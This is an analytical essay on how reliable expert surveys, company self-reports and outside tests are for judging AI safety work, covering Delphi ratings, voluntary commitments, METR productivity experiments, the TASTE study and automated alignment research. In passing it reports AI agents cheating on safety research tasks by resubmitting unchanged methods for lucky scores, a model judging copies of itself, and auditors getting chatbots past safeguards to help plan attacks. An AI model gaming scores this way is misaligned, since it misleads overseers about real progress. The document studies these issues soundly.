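Monitoring agents and detecting hidden capabilities rank in the top two under both alternative rules. Neither rule is obviously right, and a minimum of five would exclude 34 of the 76 ranked areas. But a funder who wants a safe choice from this survey has better reason to pick either of those two areas than the published winner.

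### The question about harm to AI systems

Experts in the Delphi study interpreted its question about AI welfare in different ways but still gave numerical answers. This problem differs from that of people who know they don't understand a question, who can answer "don't know".

Since the severity scale did not cover harm to AI systems, Saeri and colleagues told experts to use the column on human and civil rights and adjust it where appropriate. Experts' written comments show that they did this in different ways. One put the chance that the risk "is nothing" above 99.999%, but thought that if AI systems could suffer, their suffering might be many orders of magnitude worse than that of all factory farming. Another thought current systems very probably had no welfare to harm, and instead considered the damage people might do by wrongly believing that they did.

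These two people could have given the same rating for different reasons, one concerned about machines suffering and the other about humans being confused. The vulnerability questions had a similar fault, since all seven groups listed were people or institutions. On responsibility, experts disagreed about whether the harm to be prevented was to AI systems or to humans. Because such answers address different questions, their average doesn't estimate any single quantity.

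Moving the AI welfare ratings to the supplement, with an explanation, was better than publishing the average without comment or deleting it. Saeri and colleagues were less careful in the abstract, which counts AI welfare among the 24 risks that all had more than a 5% chance of catastrophe even with precautions. If the ratings are too muddled to chart, they should also be left out of that count, and the claim should cover 23 risks.

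Leaving an item out can also mislead readers, because those who look only at the charts could conclude that nobody on the panel cared about it. One expert named the neglect of AI welfare as a top-three concern. Splitting the question in two would probably have helped. The first part would cover how likely AI systems are to be capable of suffering harm and how bad that harm would be, and the second would cover how much harm people might do by being wrong about this.

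The researchers discovered the problem only because they had asked for reasons as well as numbers. Schuett and colleagues did not ask people why they agreed or disagreed, which they list as a limitation. They could tell that 13 people did not understand one item or could not judge it, but not whether the other 38 all interpreted it the same way.

### What a better record would contain

The easiest improvement is to publish how many people saw each item, skipped it, chose "don't know" and chose "neutral". For enterprise risk management, 51 people saw the item, none skipped it, 13 chose "don't know" and 6 chose "neutral". With these counts and the ratings, anyone could apply whichever rule for handling such answers suited their purpose. For instance, a company deciding whether staff would understand a proposed policy needs to count the "don't know" answers, while a researcher comparing the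 views of informed people may want to leave them out.

Researchers could also ask how confident people are in each answer. In the Delphi study, an expert either claimed knowledge of a risk or did not, so someone who had read two papers on it counted as much as someone who had studied it for ten years. A confidence rating would show whether these two kinds of expert disagree. Giving confident people more weight in the average would be risky, since people can be confident and wrong, and specialists may be most confident about the field they like best. Publishing the results separately for confident and less confident raters avoids this problem.

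Researchers should then report the main results under several rules and point out which ones change. Many results will stay the same. In the 2023 survey, 50 of the 51 respondents agreed that companies should assess a model's risks before releasing it, and nobody answered "don't know", so every rule gives 98%. Choosing the main rule before seeing the answers also helps, because otherwise a researcher can pick, even unintentionally, the one that gives the neatest ranking. Schuett and colleagues registered their analysis plan in advance and published a list of their departures from it.

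Confidence ratings make a survey longer. O'Brien and colleagues told specialists to expect about ten minutes per category, and they got fewer responses than they had hoped for. Asking for confidence on both importance and tractability would double the number of ratings. One confidence question per research area would be a reasonable compromise. Counting "don't know" answers and skipped questions takes respondents no extra time, because the survey software can record both.

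## How well the ratings hold up against outside evidence

The number of "don't know" answers shows how many people could not judge an item, but those who did judge it may still have been wrong. Checking their ratings requires evidence that they did not supply, such as an experiment or a test. Developers' accounts of their own safeguards are easier to check this way than forecasts of harm. Anyone with access to a safeguard can test it now, whereas nobody can yet say whether the Delphi panel or the forecasting tournaments came closer on the chance of a catastrophe by 2030.

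### Why developers may misjudge their own safeguards

Most people want to look competent when they describe their own work, and employees of an AI company also have commercial and legal reasons to sound confident. An admission that a safeguard often fails could drive away customers or be cited in court. The Future of Life Institute notes that wrongful-death lawsuits against major AI companies have multiplied.

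A company can also withhold an answer that would look bad. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports on a study by SemiAnalysis, a technology research firm, of 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies since 2021. SemiAnalysis could find published safety results for only 31 of the models, and only nine of those results were available by launch. The companies may have tested the rest in private, and SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figures for American developers.

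Selective publication misleads readers even if every published number is accurate. If a company tests ten models and publishes only the three best results, anyone who averages the published scores will overestimate how safe its models are.

Other developers, such as those Lee and colleagues interviewed at IBM, lacked reliable ways to test whether their safeguards worked. If a survey had asked them how effective the safeguards were, even honest answers would have been guesses.

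Survey design can reduce some of these errors. Anonymity gives respondents less reason to make themselves look good, and requiring companies to report every test would stop them from reporting only the best ones. Neither step helps if a developer has never measured what the survey asks about. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that policymakers know little about how well developers' safeguards work, and the AI Safety Index cannot fill that gap because it has to assume that companies' official reports are true.

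### Checking companies' promises

In 2023, the White House persuaded leading AI companies to make eight voluntary commitments, such as testing their models for dangers and protecting unreleased model weights. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored the 16 signatories in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, taken word for word from the text. A company got a point for an item if its own public documents up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what the item described.

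The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, or 25 of the 30 items, and Apple came last with 13%. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

The 16 companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, averaging 17% across its three items. Only Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI earned any points.

Those zeros are weak evidence of poor security. As in the AI Safety Index, a company that had done the work but not described it scored the same as one that had done nothing. Companies have a reasonable excuse for not describing their security in detail, since doing so might help someone steal their weights. Some signatories also barely develop models, so they had few weights to protect.

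The high scores need similar caution. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves, excluding news reports and outside analysis. OpenAI's 83% therefore means that the company had published an account covering 25 of the 30 items. The study checks whether a self-report exists and is specific enough to count, but not whether it is true.

The scoring study also can't show whether the promises changed anything. MIT Technology Review's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?* (2024) reports what the first seven signatories said they had done in the year since signing. They described more technical work, such as watermarking AI-generated content and attacking their own models to find flaws. Rishi Bommasani, who reviewed the replies and later co-wrote the scoring study, said it was unclear whether the companies would have taken these steps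 anyway.

Promises are easier to check when they have a deadline and a visible product. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised that by February 10, 2025 they would set out policies for evaluating severe risks from their most advanced models. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group that campaigns on AI companies' conduct, found that ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. It gave no company more than a B- and failed six. The group may grade harshly, but anyone can confirm whether a company has published a policy.

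A company can publish a weak safety policy, though. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared 12 companies' policies with risk management standards from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They worked for SaferAI, which also supplied evidence to the AI Safety Index. The median company scored about 18%, and they calculate that a company that adopted every good practice already used by any of the 12 would score 54%.

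Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their more serious complaint is that the commitments are too vague for outsiders to tell whether a company has kept them. This affects every study that scores companies on their promises. A scorer who counts only broken promises would rank a company that promises suitable precautions above one that promises to pause development at a specific threshold, because outsiders can hardly tell when the vaguer promise has been broken.

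### When people can compare their beliefs with a measurement

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, asked developers how much an AI tool was helping them and also measured the effect. The study concerns programming speed rather than safety, but it tests whether developers can judge how much difference something has made to their own work, which they also need to do when rating a safeguard.

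The researchers worked at METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do. They recruited 16 experienced programmers, who listed real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The programmers forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and a simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on it. They completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and usually recorded their screens.

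The researchers also described the experiment in detail to experts in machine learning and economics and asked them to predict the result. The table converts everyone's answers into the time that AI-assisted work would take on a task that needs 100 minutes without AI:

| Source | Minutes with AI |
|---|---|
| Programmers' forecast before starting | 76 |
| Programmers' estimate after finishing | 80 |
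| Machine learning experts' forecast | 62 |
| Economics experts' forecast | 61 |
| Measured result | 119 |

The programmers thought AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. They had little reason to overstate the benefit, since they were not selling the AI tools and METR paid them by the hour. Their estimate after doing the work was only four percentage points closer to the truth than their forecast beforehand.

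The measured result depends on the programmers' own reports of how long each task took. Because a coin flip had decided which tasks allowed AI, Becker and colleagues could compare the times for the two groups of tasks. The programmers went wrong when they had to compare the time a task took with the time it would have taken otherwise, which they never saw.

A team that rates its own safeguard can count the failures that still happened, but not how many would have happened without it. For example, if an agent leaked customer data twice last month, the safeguard prevented 95% of leaks if there would otherwise have been 40, but none if there would have been two anyway.

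The result applies to 16 programmers using the AI tools of early 2025, and the true slowdown could plausibly have been anywhere from 2% to 39%. METR (2026) began a larger experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. AI cut the time taken by an estimated 18% among the returning programmers and 4% among the new ones, but both estimates are compatible with no speedup.

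METR considers the new data unreliable because so many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do by hand. One participant completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI. The experiment therefore missed the people and tasks that AI probably helped most, and METR thinks the real speedup in early 2026 was likely larger than before. The programmers were wrong in 2025 to believe that AI made them faster, but they may be right today.

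Companies would have similar trouble measuring safeguards, because few would switch off a data filter for half their customers to see how many leaks it prevents. They could run that comparison on a copy of the product with invented customer records, though the test would be somewhat less realistic.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. They typically said that AI made them three times as fast but that the value of their work had risen only by a factor of 1.4 to 2, depending on how the question was worded. Two questions about value were meant to produce equivalent answers but did not. Most respondents were fairly consistent across questions, but METR points out that consistency cannot show whether their perceptions match reality.

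Seven people claimed at least a tenfold increase in value on two or more questions. METR was able to check public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated the increase. Its own employees gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have learned caution from the earlier experiment, or they may have overcorrected.

METR recommends that companies ask managers or productivity researchers about productivity gains rather than the workers themselves. A safety survey could similarly ask the staff who investigate failures as well as those who built the safeguards. McKinsey's survey of organisations went to people responsible for governing AI, many of whom were probably describing their own work.

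### What an outside test adds

An independent tester can choose the conditions of a test, and these can affect the score as much as the model does. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles under the standard set-up, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. It scored 99.9% under a set-up that preserves its earlier reasoning between steps. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI used the higher score to announce an era of artificial general intelligence, and that OpenAI revised five published figures after the launch.

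Both scores are real, and customers who use the second set-up may well get the better performance. But a reader who saw only OpenAI's headline would not know how much of the result came from the set-up. The benchmark measures ability rather than safety, but safety tests involve similar choices, such as how many attempts an attacker gets or which tools an agent can use.

A tester also has to decide what counts as a failure. Anthropic reported cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%) when its own agents, running on Claude Opus 4.8, did AI safety research (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*).

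In 26 of the 39 cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a lucky score, which another tester might not count as cheating. Claude Opus 4.8 also made the final decision on which suspicious cases were cheating, so it was judging copies of itself. An outside tester that ran several companies' agents on the same tasks, with one definition of cheating, would avoid both problems. It could also show whether some of a company's models cheat more than others, whereas the AI Safety Index gives the whole company one grade per domain.

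After US government auditors got past the safeguards of four popular chatbots, OpenAI reran some of the requests on a newer model and reported more refusals. The auditors had not independently verified that result, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026).

Audits could make outside checks more regular. The Future of Life Institute credits Anthropic with a commitment to third-party audits and recommends that Google DeepMind and Meta set up audits too. An audit's value depends on whether the auditors run their own tests or mostly review the company's documents.

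### Whether experts agree on which research is better

Machine learning experts and economics experts gave almost identical forecasts of the result of METR's first experiment, and both groups were wrong by more than 55 percentage points. Agreement among experts therefore doesn't guarantee that they are right. Disagreement is more informative, because when two people give opposite answers to a factual question, at least one of them is wrong.

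In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test of how well AI models judge proposals for AI safety research. To build it, they first had to find out how far human researchers agree. An AI model wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers on each question. They spent about six minutes on each proposal and recorded how confident they were. Pairs of researchers then discussed their disagreements and could revise their scores.

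Baig and colleagues checked how often a researcher's preference between two proposals for the same question matched those of the other pair, whom the researcher had not talked to. A coin flip would match half the time. The number of comparisons is in brackets:

| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 56% (123) | 46% (114) |
| Medium | 49% (171) | 42% (174) |
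| Strong | 59% (76) | 68% (65) |
| All | 53% (370) | 49% (353) |

Overall, the researchers agreed about as often as expected by chance, and discussion did not help. Agreement was clearly better than chance only among researchers who felt strongly confident after discussion. This is some evidence for asking people how confident they are, although keeping only the confident answers meant dropping more than four in five comparisons.

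The study's best-known figure, 77%, is for an easier task. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart while strongly confident about both. This left 92 pairs, many of which compared proposals that answered different questions. Other researchers' scores favoured the same proposal in an estimated 77% of cases, based on 85 of the pairs. The best AI model matched the chosen answers 60% of the time, so replacing the human panel with a model would not solve the problem.

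Agreement can be converted into a rough estimate of accuracy. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, each expert spots it with probability *p*, and the experts make their mistakes independently. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

On these assumptions, 77% agreement when the choice is clear implies that an expert picks the better proposal about 87% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.87), and 53% agreement across all the pairs implies about 62%. If experts share mistaken beliefs, as METR's forecasters did, their accuracy could be much lower.

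This is a reason for caution about the survey by O'Brien and colleagues, in which three or four people often decided an area's rank. Those specialists had about ten minutes for a whole category of research and did not discuss their answers. Their task may have been easier in one respect, however. The TASTE proposals had already been through several rounds of filtering, which had removed most of the weak ones, and choosing between two decent proposals is probably harder than choosing between monitoring AI agents and the theory of deep learning.

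Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the disagreements by cause. About 37% came from misreading, unclear text, doubt about whether a proposal answered the question, or ignorance of earlier work. Clearer descriptions and more time could reduce these. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new situations, which is close to a dispute about tractability. In 21%, the researchers weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently, or combined them differently. Asking about importance and tractability separately, as O'Brien and colleagues did, at least shows which of the two people disagree about.

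TASTE does not measure whether experts can recognise tractable research. The researchers gave each proposal an overall score, which combines its tractability with its importance and how well it was written, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. Ten people from one fellowship programme and one research centre also cannot represent the whole field.

### Whether experts' ideas work

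Chen and colleagues did carry out the ideas. They chose ten ways AI models misbehave, such as deceiving people, flattering them or giving in to jailbreaks, and looked for training methods that would reduce each one. Teams of five AI agents proposed methods, used them to train small models for about half an hour at a time, checked the scores and repeated the process for up to 48 hours.

Twenty-eight human researchers also contributed 30 ideas across seven of the ten problems. Each researcher had worked on AI safety for at least a year and had written a paper on at least one of the ten problems. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which Chen and colleagues then implemented and tested in the same way.

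The score is the share of the distance to a perfect result that a method covers. If a model gives honest answers 60% of the time and a method raises this to 80%, it has covered half the distance. Each problem had three to five benchmarks, and the researchers combined the results with a *geometric mean*, which multiplies *n* numbers together and takes the *n*th root. A method that covers half the distance on two benchmarks but makes no progress on a third therefore scores zero. Methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities also scored zero.

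The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to get ahead. On three of the problems, no human idea scored above zero. The people who proposed the ideas had published in the field, so their first ideas often failed even on problems they knew. Some of the failures may have been partial, because an idea that worked on most of the benchmarks could still score zero.

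Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the humans had one attempt and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. The agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts, and because scores are noisy, it was probably partly luck. An experienced researcher who could also run 150 experiments might have done much better.

In a second, fairer experiment, the researchers started 30 new runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups performed about equally well. This suggests that, on these problems, an expert's view of the most promising direction added little once agents could easily try many directions. However, all the agents still had some human input, because they had read a survey of research that humans had mostly written.

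Anthropic employs some of the researchers and sells the model the agents run on, so the results are good for its business. But Chen and colleagues released their code and benchmarks, so outsiders can repeat the work.

The study bears on tractability because agents cost far less per hour than human researchers. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, excluding the hardware used for training, and paid their human researchers $150 an hour. At those rates, $10 million would buy about 67,000 hours of human work or 2.5 million hours of agents' work. The specialists in O'Brien and colleagues' survey gave their ratings by March 2025, when agents could do much less research, so their tractability ratings are probably too low for problems on which an agent can try a method and get a score.

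Chen and colleagues studied failures that already had public benchmarks, which many safety problems lack, and they warn that their results may not carry over to research that is hard to check. Their main experiments used small models. In an early test on a larger one, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 to a score of 65% in an automated audit, compared with 72% for the released model. The researchers did not test whether such gains survive extensive further training on other tasks.

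In the survey, defending against jailbreaks and finding out what a model knows but does not reveal both averaged 3.25 for tractability. Chen and colleagues' agents made measurable progress on the first within two days, at least against three known types of attack. The agents did not attempt the second, which the researchers cite as an example of a task that is hard to supervise because nobody can reliably score an answer. More attempts would help far more with the first problem than with the second, but funders can't see this difference from the identical ratings.
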